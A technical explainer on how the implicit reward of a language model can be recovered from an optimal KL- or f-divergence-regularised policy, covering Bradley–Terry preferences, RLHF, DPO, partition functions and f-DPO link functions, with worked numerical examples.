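# Recovering a reward function from an optimal KL- or f-divergence-regularised policy, and its use in alignment algorithms

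## Rewards, preferences and regularised policies

The implicit reward of a language model is the reward function for which that model strikes the best possible balance between high reward and closeness to a fixed starting model. Developers commonly train language models towards such a balance by making high-scoring responses more probable while penalising departures from the starting model. If the training has reached its optimum, the probabilities that the two models give to a response, together with the size and form of the penalty, determine the reward of that response up to an amount that depends only on the prompt.

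The relation is useful because good reward functions are hard to obtain. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers usually train one network to predict human judgements of quality and then train the language model against that network. A developer can instead fit the implicit reward directly to the human judgements, which also trains the language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this algorithm, known as DPO, and many variants followed. The relation also lets a developer use a finished model to score responses that another model wrote.

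### Language models as policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) states its goal as choosing the policy with the greatest expected sum of rewards. A robot takes many actions in turn, and each one changes the situation in which it takes the next. The usual set-up for language models is simpler. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a set-up in which a prompt x comes from a dataset, the model writes a complete response y, the response receives one reward, and the episode ends. Researchers call a one-step task like this a bandit problem.

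The policy is then the language model, treated as a probability distribution over whole responses. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y. This product is very small for a long response, but anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can compute its logarithm by adding up the logarithms of those probabilities.

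The reference policy, π_ref, is a second language model that stays fixed during training. It is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model to imitate example answers, and π starts training from that same model. Often π_ref also wrote the responses that people later judged, but *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a different model may have written them. When the model behind a preference dataset was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues trained a substitute reference on the preferred responses. This reduced the difference between the reference and the model that wrote the responses, but did not eliminate it.

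A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to each response. The following example has one prompt, three possible responses, and a penalty strength β of 1. All logarithms are natural.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |

The reference policy gives the worst response most often, and its expected reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. In practice nobody observes the rewards in the last column, so developers have to infer them from what people choose.

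### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The data usually consist of comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt x with two responses and marks the better one, which yields a triple of the prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

Getting from choices to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If the strength is the exponential of a reward, p_i = exp(r_i), then dividing top and bottom by exp(r_i) gives

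P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the example the strengths of A, B and C are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Labellers therefore choose B over A with probability 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731, and C over A with probability 7.389 / 8.389 = 0.881. They also choose C over B with probability 0.731, because the gap in reward is again 1.

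Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, connect the Bradley–Terry formula to random noise. Suppose that the labeller perceives each reward with an independent error drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) and picks whichever response looks better. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. On this reading, the 11.9% of comparisons in which A beats C are mistakes caused by these errors. The model does not separately represent labellers who really do prefer A.

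The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 5, 6 and 7 would produce the same choices as 0, 1 and 2. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. No amount of preference data can determine this constant, called the offset. Developers commonly set it by convention, for instance by shifting the rewards so that they average zero.

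The reward differences can be recovered from the choice probabilities. If labellers choose B over A 73.1% of the time, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.731 / 0.269), which is 1. Under the model, these gaps add, so a gap of 1 from A to B and another from B to C imply a gap of 2 from A to C. If most labellers chose B over A, C over B, and A over C, no assignment of rewards could reproduce those majorities. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this restriction to transitive preferences as a motive for methods that treat preference learning as a game and do without a scalar reward. Results that rely on Bradley–Terry hold only to the extent that the restriction is harmless.

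### The two stages of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two stages, after supervised fine-tuning. The first stage trains an explicit reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to minimise

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over the comparisons. If C beat A in some comparison, a reward model that put C two points ahead would incur a loss of 0.127, and one that put C two points behind would incur 2.127. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that set the pattern for later work, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage and 31,000 at the next, by Lambert's account.

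The second stage trains the policy against the reward model. For each prompt it seeks the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average, again over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability onto responses that the reference rarely gives. Since a response is a string of discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. They typically use a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO): sample responses, give each the score r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and make the high-scoring ones more likely.

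According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Lambert reproduces a result from Bai and colleagues (2022) that supports the concern about accuracy. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each part, then optimised a policy against one model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. In worse cases, an over-optimised model repeats itself, switches languages or fills its answers with special characters. A KL penalty towards the reference remains the most popular safeguard, and most RLHF implementations in 2026 include one.

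Three candidate policies show the trade-off in the example, at β = 1.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL(π \|\| π_ref) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A and C exchanged | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.275 | 1.025 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1.609 | 0.391 |

Always giving the best response, C, earns the highest reward but the lowest objective, because the reference policy gives C only one time in five and the penalty for departing from it is large. The ranking depends on β. At β = 0.1, the penalty on this third policy shrinks to 0.161 and its objective is the highest, at 1.839. At β = 10, the reference policy has the highest objective of the three. The policy that maximises the objective over all policies has a closed form, and inverting it gives the implicit reward.

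### Other ways of measuring departure

KL(π || π_ref) belongs to a larger family of penalties. Write u = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) for the probability ratio of a response, and take any convex function f on the positive numbers that has f(1) = 0 and is strictly convex around 1. The f-divergence of π from π_ref is the average of f(u) under the reference policy:

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) f(u), summed over all responses y.

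The function f is the generator of the divergence. The average of u under the reference is always 1, so by convexity the average of f(u) is at least f(1) = 0. The penalty is therefore never negative.

The generator f(u) = u log u produces KL(π || π_ref), since the factor u turns an average under π_ref into an average under π. For the policy that exchanges A and C, the ratios are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, so the values of u log u are −0.367, 0 and 2.291. Their average under π_ref, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, is 0.275, as in the table. The generator −log u produces the divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(π_ref || π). Wang and colleagues replace the KL term in the RLHF objective with a general D_f, and the derivative of f then determines how a probability ratio translates into a reward.

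The policy that always answers C has KL(π || π_ref) = 1.609, but its KL(π_ref || π) is infinite because it gives zero probability to other responses that the reference can give. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that, in general, KL(π || π_ref) discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference, while KL(π_ref || π) penalises the policy for giving too little probability to responses that the reference supports.

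The names of the two KL directions are easy to confuse. In work on RLHF, KL(π || π_ref) is the "reverse" KL and KL(π_ref || π) the "forward" KL, so the usual penalty is the reverse one. The same terms are also used for comparisons with distributions other than the reference. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses "reverse KL" for the divergence between the policy in training and the optimal policy, and proves that minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the whole RLHF objective. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also applies the terms to a comparison between the policy in training and its own earlier version. In all of these uses, "reverse" means that the policy in training comes first, but the word alone does not identify the second distribution, so it helps to write out the formula with both arguments.

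### What researchers make of the relation

Researchers agree on the algebra that links an optimal policy to its reward, but they draw three different practical conclusions from it. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model is unnecessary, since DPO trains the policy directly by fitting its implicit reward to the comparisons. Wang and colleagues keep that one-step training but argue for replacing the KL penalty, which they blame for a loss of variety in the responses. Others would keep the explicit reward model and train the policy against it, even though the algebra appears to make it redundant. These groups disagree on two questions of fact. The first is how training changes the probabilities of responses absent from the preference data, which are nearly all the responses a model could give. The second is whether a policy's implicit reward ranks new responses as accurately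 as an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons.

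## Recovering the reward under a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives it in terms of the policy. The derivation needs only algebra and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

### The optimal policy

If a policy can give any distribution of responses to each prompt, its behaviour on one prompt does not constrain its behaviour on another. The problem then splits into a separate problem for each prompt x, with the objective

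J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where both sums run over all responses y. Since r(x, y) equals β log exp(r(x, y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] ).

This resembles a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets do not generally sum to 1. Call their sum Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

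Dividing each term by Z(x) produces a proper probability distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and substituting Z(x) π*(y|x) for the square brackets gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*).

The normalising constant Z(x), also called the partition function, does not depend on π, so the policy affects the objective only through the second term. That term is zero when π = π* and negative for every other policy. So π* is the unique optimum, and the objective's value there is β log Z(x).

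In the running example, with β = 1, the calculation is as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.793 | 1 |

The highest possible objective is log 2.793 = 1.027. The policy that swaps the probabilities of A and C reaches 1.025, and the shortfall of 0.002 is its KL divergence from π*. The policy that always gives C falls short by 0.637, which is −log 0.529.

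Response B has a reward of 1, above the reference policy's average of 0.7, but its probability falls from 0.3 to 0.292. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) states the general rule that the optimal policy makes a response more probable if and only if its reward exceeds a baseline that varies from prompt to prompt. This baseline is β log Z(x), by the formula for π*, and equals 1.027 here. It always lies between the reference policy's average reward and the highest available reward, approaching the average when β is large and the maximum when β is small.

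The closed form predates DPO. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Training a policy on the penalised objective then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimising a KL divergence from it. Korbak and colleagues use this interpretation to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would collapse onto the highest-reward response even if the reward function described human preferences perfectly.

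### Reading the reward back

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π*, multiplying by β and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, and the second is the offset.

| Response | Optimal / reference probability | Log ratio | Log ratio + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.358 | −1.027 | 0 |
| B | 0.973 | −0.027 | 1 |
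| C | 2.645 | 0.973 | 2 |

The log ratios are the true rewards minus 1.027. Subtracting one log ratio from another cancels this offset, so someone who saw only the two policies could work out that C's reward is exactly 1 higher than B's and exactly 2 higher than A's. The Bradley–Terry model uses only such differences, so DPO never has to compute Z.

Recovering the reward this way depends on the penalty. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, had established this before researchers applied the idea to language models. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that an agent with no regularisation typically uses a single action in each situation, and that its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. Without a penalty, always giving C is optimal for the rewards 0, 1 and 2, but also for 0, 1.99 and 2, or for −50, 0 and 2. *Identifiability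 and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a greedy agent reveals only which action has the highest value, not how far the others fall short. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy still gives the worse responses some of the time, and their probabilities show how much worse they are.

The offset is the only part of the reward that cannot be recovered from the optimal policy. For a known β and π_ref, this policy is a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum) of r/β + log π_ref. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the fact that two sets of inputs give the same softmax exactly when they differ by a constant. Two rewards with the same optimal policy must therefore differ by a constant on each prompt. In tasks with many steps, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized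 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that compatible rewards can differ in more complicated ways, which also depend on the situations an action leads to. This extra ambiguity matters for rewards on single tokens, but it disappears when the whole response is one action.

### The lost offset

The offset can differ between prompts, so implicit rewards cannot be compared across prompts. Suppose that a second prompt has three responses, each with a reward of 2. The optimal policy for that prompt is the reference policy, so all three log ratios are 0. Response C to the original prompt also has a reward of 2, but its log ratio is 0.973. A third prompt with rewards of −10, −9 and −8 and the same reference probabilities as the original would have the same log ratios, so its best response would also have a log ratio of 0.973, despite a reward of −8.

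The missing number carries real information about the prompt. Averaging the formula for r over the reference policy's responses shows that

average reward of π_ref = β log Z(x) − β KL(π_ref || π*),

which in the example is 1.027 − 0.327 = 0.7. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left-hand side is the reference policy's accuracy on that question. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses a learned estimate of Z to track how hard each question is during training, with an earlier version of the policy in the role of the reference. The KL term stayed below 0.004 throughout training, so the method drops it and estimates accuracy from Z alone.

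Estimating Z is otherwise hard because the sum runs over every possible response. Z is also the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, so it can be estimated by averaging over a sample of responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that this works badly when a few responses have very high rewards, because they are rare in the sample but dominate the average. In the running example with β = 0.1, Z is about 97 million, nearly all of it from response C. A sample of five responses from the reference policy would contain no C about a third of the time, and would then give an estimate of at most about 22,000.

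The same work avoids the difficulty by using a response's quantile as the reward instead of its score. The quantile is the share of the reference policy's responses to the prompt that score no higher. If scores have no ties, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z is always β(exp(1/β) − 1). A developer can then fit the policy to the reward of a single response, without a second response to cancel the offset. However, the recovered reward is only a rank among the reference policy's answers to that prompt, so an answer at the 90th percentile gets the same reward whether the prompt is easy or hopelessly hard.

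### Why β and the reference must be known

Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with β = 2 have the same optimal policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1, because only r/β enters the formula. A policy alone therefore determines the ratios between reward gaps but not their size. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states the rule that multiplying the reward by c at penalty strength β gives the same optimal policy as keeping the original reward and using penalty strength β/c.

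This rule matters for RLHF because many implementations stabilise training by whitening the rewards, which means subtracting each batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that the subtraction has almost no effect on the optimum, while the division multiplies the effective penalty strength by the standard deviation. A developer who sets β to 0.1 and whitens rewards with a standard deviation of 3 is in effect training on the original rewards at β = 0.3. Multiplying the log ratio by 0.1 then recovers the whitened reward, which is a third the size of the original. The standard deviation also changes as the policy changes, so the effective β drifts during training.

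Preference data fix the size of the reward gaps through the log odds of the labellers' choices. In DPO, β is then a free parameter that sets how far the policy should move in response to a given gap. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. A ranking alone does not fix the optimal policy. If two reward models rank A, B and C identically but the second has gaps twice as large, then at β = 1 the optimal policy gives C 53% of the time under the first and 80% under the second.

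An error about the reference policy is worse than an error about β because it distorts the reward gaps unevenly. If someone had the optimal policy from the example but wrongly believed that the reference gave each response a probability of one third, the log ratios would give a gap of 0.489 for B over A and 0.595 for C over B, when both gaps are really 1. The error in the reference probabilities becomes part of the recovered reward.

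The reference can be a mixture of models. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) study a method that repeatedly trains a model to tell human answers from those of its own previous version. They add KL penalties for departing from the previous version and from the original base model, with weights α and 1 − α. Together, these are equivalent to a single KL penalty towards a geometric mixture of the two models, proportional to π_prev^α × π_base^(1−α). Recovering the reward therefore requires the log ratio to this mixture, because the log ratio to the base model alone would give the wrong reward differences between answers. The mixture's normalising constant depends only on the prompt, so it becomes part of the offset.

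### Equivalence classes of rewards

Rafailov and colleagues group rewards into equivalence classes. Two reward functions r and r′ are in the same class if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) depends only on x. In the example, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (5, 6, 7) and (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) are in the same class, while (0, 2, 4) is in a different one.

Their Lemma 1 states that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model and under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends it from pairs to longer rankings. Lemma 2 states that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. This is because adding a function g(x) to the reward multiplies both π_ref exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(g(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Together, the lemmas mean that finding the optimal policy doesn't require the information missing from preference data.

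Lemma 2 applies only to the optimum, not to the process of finding it. PPO works from samples, and a badly chosen offset makes its updates noisier. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier implementations dealt with this by learning a baseline or by subtracting the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt.

DPO relies on Theorem 1, which states that if β is positive and π_ref gives every response a positive probability, then every class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from an arbitrary r in the class. The result equals β log(π*/π_ref) by the inverse formula, and it is still in the class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. A developer can therefore search only among log ratios without excluding any pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows.

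Each class contains exactly one log ratio, r = β log(π/π_ref). Its normalising constant is 1 because π_ref exp(r/β) equals π, whose probabilities sum to 1. The rewards (0, 1, 2) have Z = 2.793 and (5, 6, 7) have Z = 414.6. Subtracting log Z from either triple gives (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973). This convention differs from the common one of shifting rewards to average zero, since these log ratios average −0.327 under the reference policy and 0.323 under the optimal policy.

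### Every policy is optimal for its own log ratio

Conversely, any policy π, good or bad, that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref is the exact optimum of a KL-penalised problem. The reward in that problem is β log(π/π_ref). Its normalising constant is 1, so the optimal policy is π_ref × (π/π_ref), which is π.

Suppose that a labelling error reverses every comparison in a dataset, and training produces the policy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which usually gives the worst response, A. At β = 1, the reward recovered from its log ratios is 0.336 for A, −0.405 for B and −0.693 for C. The policy is optimal for this reward under the KL penalty, although the reward ranks A first and C last. The untrained reference policy is optimal too, for a reward that is zero everywhere.

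Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use this generality to treat any fine-tuned model as the solution of a KL-penalised problem with its pretrained version as the reference. One of their models, Vicuna, is Llama-1 fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, so its training involved no explicit reward. Their method adds the log ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its pretrained version to the log probabilities of a much larger pretrained model. Across three model families and two datasets, this closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and a large fine-tuned one, as judged by GPT-4. This is good evidence that the log ratio captures a change in behaviour that carries over to another model. Whether people want that change is a separate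 question, which Mitchell and colleagues tested by having GPT-4 rate the responses.

The identity does not show that a model has learned the reward in its training data, because it would hold equally for a model trained with the labels reversed. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) nevertheless cites it to justify treating models trained by supervised fine-tuning or DPO as having implicitly learned the reward function embedded in their data. These models may well have learned something close to that function, but showing this requires evidence about the training, or a comparison between their log ratios and independent human judgements.

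Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. They train models to write code, and rank one program above another if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. The policy's log ratios serve as the scores in a Plackett–Luce model of these rankings. They prove that the policy is optimal for its own scores throughout training, but warn that this is not the same as maximising a fixed reward from the tests. The scores change with each update, and all the information about which programs are better comes from the test results.

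### The conditions for recovery

A policy is optimal for its own log ratio under very few assumptions. The log ratio equals the reward a developer trained on, up to the offset, only if several further conditions hold.

The reference policy must give positive probability to every response of interest. If π_ref(y|x) is zero, then π*(y|x) is zero for any finite reward, and their ratio is undefined. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes alignment under a KL penalty as reweighting the responses that the base model already supports and giving the rest no probability. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so the condition usually holds in theory. It fails if the reference policy samples only from its most likely tokens, as many deployed systems do.

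The rewards must also be finite. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) ensures this by assuming that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If labellers always chose C over A, the log odds would be infinite, and no finite pair of rewards could reproduce the choice. Absolute prohibitions raise the same problem. Korbak and colleagues consider a rule that a dialogue system must never curse, which sets the probability of some responses to zero and rescales the rest. Forbidding A in the example gives the policy (0, 0.6, 0.4), with log ratios of minus infinity, 0.693 and 0.693. The sum Z must also be finite, which it always is if rewards have an upper limit.

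The derivation assumes that π can be any distribution. But a real language model has a fixed number of parameters, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) observes that the implicit rewards such a model can represent are a strict subset of all possible rewards, so the true reward may not match any of them.

Finally, training must reach the optimum, and here a good objective value is weaker evidence than it appears. For a policy π that falls short of the optimum,

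β log(π/π_ref) = r − β log Z + β log(π/π*),

so the last term is an error in the recovered reward. The policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has an objective within 0.002 of the maximum, but its log ratios are −0.916, 0 and 0.916, which makes both reward gaps about 8% too small. Much larger errors are possible for rare responses, because the KL divergence weights each response by its probability under π. Suppose that β = 1 and the optimal policy gives some response a probability of one in a million, while the trained policy gives it one in ten thousand and is otherwise correct apart from rescaling. The objective falls by less than 0.0004, and the recovered reward for that response is too high by 4.6.

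## Recovering the reward under other convex penalties

Under any differentiable f-divergence penalty, if the optimal policy gives a response nonzero probability, the response's reward equals β f'(u) plus an offset, where u is its probability ratio and f' is the derivative of the generator. The logarithm in the KL formula is one such derivative. Under some penalties, the optimal policy gives the worst responses zero probability, so only an upper limit on their rewards can be recovered.

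### The general relation

The KL derivation gathered the reward and the penalty into a single KL divergence. Other generators do not allow this, so Wang and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for maximising a function under constraints. For one prompt, the task is to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where the probabilities must sum to 1 and none may be negative. Adding a term for each constraint produces the Lagrangian:

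L = J(π) − λ (Σ π(y|x) − 1) + Σ μ(y) π(y|x).

The multiplier λ enforces the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and each response y has a multiplier μ(y) that enforces π(y|x) ≥ 0. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions characterise the optimum. They require that the derivative of L with respect to each probability is zero, the policy satisfies the constraints, every μ(y) is zero or positive, and μ(y) π(y|x) = 0 for every response. The last condition, complementary slackness, means that μ(y) can be positive only if the policy never gives response y. When f is convex, any policy that meets these conditions is optimal.

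In the derivative of the penalty, the factor π_ref(y|x) in front of f cancels the 1/π_ref(y|x) that comes from the chain rule, which leaves β f'(u). Setting the derivative of L to zero therefore gives

r(x, y) = β f'(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x) − μ(y).

For every response that the policy sometimes gives, μ(y) is zero and the reward is β f'(u) + λ(x).

The term β f'(u) is the marginal penalty, the rate at which the total penalty grows as the policy gives response y more probability. At the optimum, reward minus marginal penalty must be the same for all responses with positive probability. If it were higher for C than for B, moving a little probability from B to C would raise the objective. The common value is λ(x), which depends only on the prompt. The function f' converts a probability ratio into a reward, so researchers call it the link function.

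For the KL penalty, f(u) = u log u and f'(u) = log u + 1, so the relation becomes r = β log u + β + λ(x). Comparing this with the earlier formula gives λ(x) = β log Z(x) − β, which is 0.027 in the running example. The extra β is the same for all responses, so it can be included in the offset.

Adding a constant to f' never matters. Replacing f(u) with f(u) + c(u − 1) raises the link function by c everywhere but leaves the divergence unchanged, because the average of u − 1 under the reference policy is zero. This explains some differences between published formulas. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, write the KL generator as u log u − (u − 1), whose derivative is log u rather than log u + 1. Multiplying f by a constant changes the penalty. Wang and colleagues define the chi-squared generator as (u − 1)², while Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting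 the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use half of that, so the same β gives twice the penalty under Wang and colleagues' definition.

### Common generators

The table uses the halved version of chi-squared. The last row is a generator that Huang and colleagues made by adding the chi-squared and KL generators.

| Penalty | f(u) | f'(u) | f' as u → 0 | f' as u → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π \|\| π_ref), "reverse" | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | ∞ |
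| KL(π_ref \|\| π), "forward" | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | log 2 |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −∞ | 1/α |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)²/2 | u − 1 | −1 | ∞ |
| Total variation | \|u − 1\|/2 | −1/2 below u = 1, 1/2 above | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mixed chi-squared and KL | (u − 1)²/2 + u log u | u + log u | −∞ | ∞ |

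The link function of the α-divergences, (1 − u^(−α))/α, includes several of the other rows as special cases, up to a constant. As α approaches 0 it becomes log u, the reverse KL link. At α = 1 it is 1 − 1/u, the forward KL link plus a constant, and at α = −1 it is u − 1, the chi-squared link. The link is finite at u = 0 when α is negative and bounded above by 1/α when α is positive, so only reverse KL has a link that is unbounded in both directions.

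*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) lists the limits at infinity for several of these generators, but it calls −log u "reverse KL", while the table lists it as forward KL.

### The normaliser is additive

Solving the relation for the policy, when every response keeps some probability, gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f')⁻¹((r(x, y) − λ(x)) / β),

where (f')⁻¹ is the inverse of the link function. The normaliser λ(x) sits inside this inverse, where it is subtracted from the reward. It has whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1.

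Wang and colleagues first print a different formula, in which the normaliser is a factor outside:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f')⁻¹(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

This is correct for the KL penalty but not in general. It works for KL because the inverse link is an exponential, and subtracting λ inside an exponential is the same as dividing by a constant outside it. With the chi-squared generator and β = 1, the inverse link is 1 + s, so the two formulas are easy to compare on the running example, which has reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

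In the additive formula, the ratios are 1 + r − λ. Their average under the reference policy is 1.7 − λ, which must equal 1, so λ = 0.7 and the ratios are 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3. In the multiplicative formula, Z = 1.7 and the ratios are 1/Z, 2/Z and 3/Z.

| Formula | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive λ | 0.15, 0.39, 0.46 | 1.31 | 0.305 | 1.005 |
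| Multiplicative Z | 0.294, 0.353, 0.353 | 1.059 | 0.106 | 0.953 |

The multiplicative policy is a valid distribution but not the optimum. Adding a constant to every reward also changes it. With rewards of 5, 6 and 7 it would be (0.448, 0.313, 0.239), which favours the worst response. The true optimum cannot change, because adding 5 to every reward adds 5 to every policy's objective. In the additive formula, λ also rises by 5, which cancels the change.

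The error does not affect Wang and colleagues' main result. They observe that a Z inside the link function would not cancel from reward differences, then return to the multipliers and derive the additive form, which their theorem uses. Wu, Shi and colleagues state the additive formula directly in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026). They also note that two rewards whose difference depends only on the prompt have the same optimal policy, which extends Lemma 2 of Rafailov and colleagues beyond KL.

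For most generators λ has no closed form, but it is easy to compute when there are few responses. Raising λ lowers every ratio, so the total probability falls steadily and equals 1 at a single value of λ. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026) proves that this value is unique and that the normaliser is continuous in β, in a related problem with losses in place of rewards. Labbi and colleagues find the value by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain it. For a language model, λ(x) is as hard to compute as Z(x).

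Preference learning does not need λ(x), which cancels from reward differences as Z(x) did. Substituting the relation into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

−log σ(β f'(u_w) − β f'(u_l)),

where u_w and u_l are the probability ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues call the resulting algorithm f-DPO. It differs from DPO only in the link function.

### The condition at zero

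Wang and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that this substitution is valid if π_ref gives every response positive probability, f' is invertible, and 0 is not in the domain of f'. Any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model then has the form β f'(π*/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Later work often repeats the third condition.

It ensures that the optimal policy gives every response positive probability. The proof needs this because complementary slackness guarantees that μ(y) is zero only for responses with positive probability. Suppose that a policy never gives response A, and a developer moves a little probability from C to A. Per unit of probability moved, expected reward falls by 2 and the penalty falls by β(f'(u_C) − f'(0)). If f' falls to minus infinity at zero, the reduction in penalty exceeds any finite loss of reward, so a policy that never gives A cannot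 be optimal. Huang and colleagues describe a penalty of this kind as a barrier that keeps every probability above zero.

The slope must therefore fall to minus infinity as u approaches zero. It is not enough for f' to be undefined at zero, because someone could define the chi-squared generator for positive u only, which would remove 0 from the domain of its derivative without changing the optimal policy. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give the exact condition for generators that are continuous from zero upwards, have a continuous derivative at positive u, and have a finite or infinite limiting slope at zero. Substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley–Terry model gives the f-DPO loss if and only if that limit is minus infinity. They prove this by showing that the substitution works exactly when every optimal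 policy gives every response positive probability, whatever the rewards, the reference policy and β.

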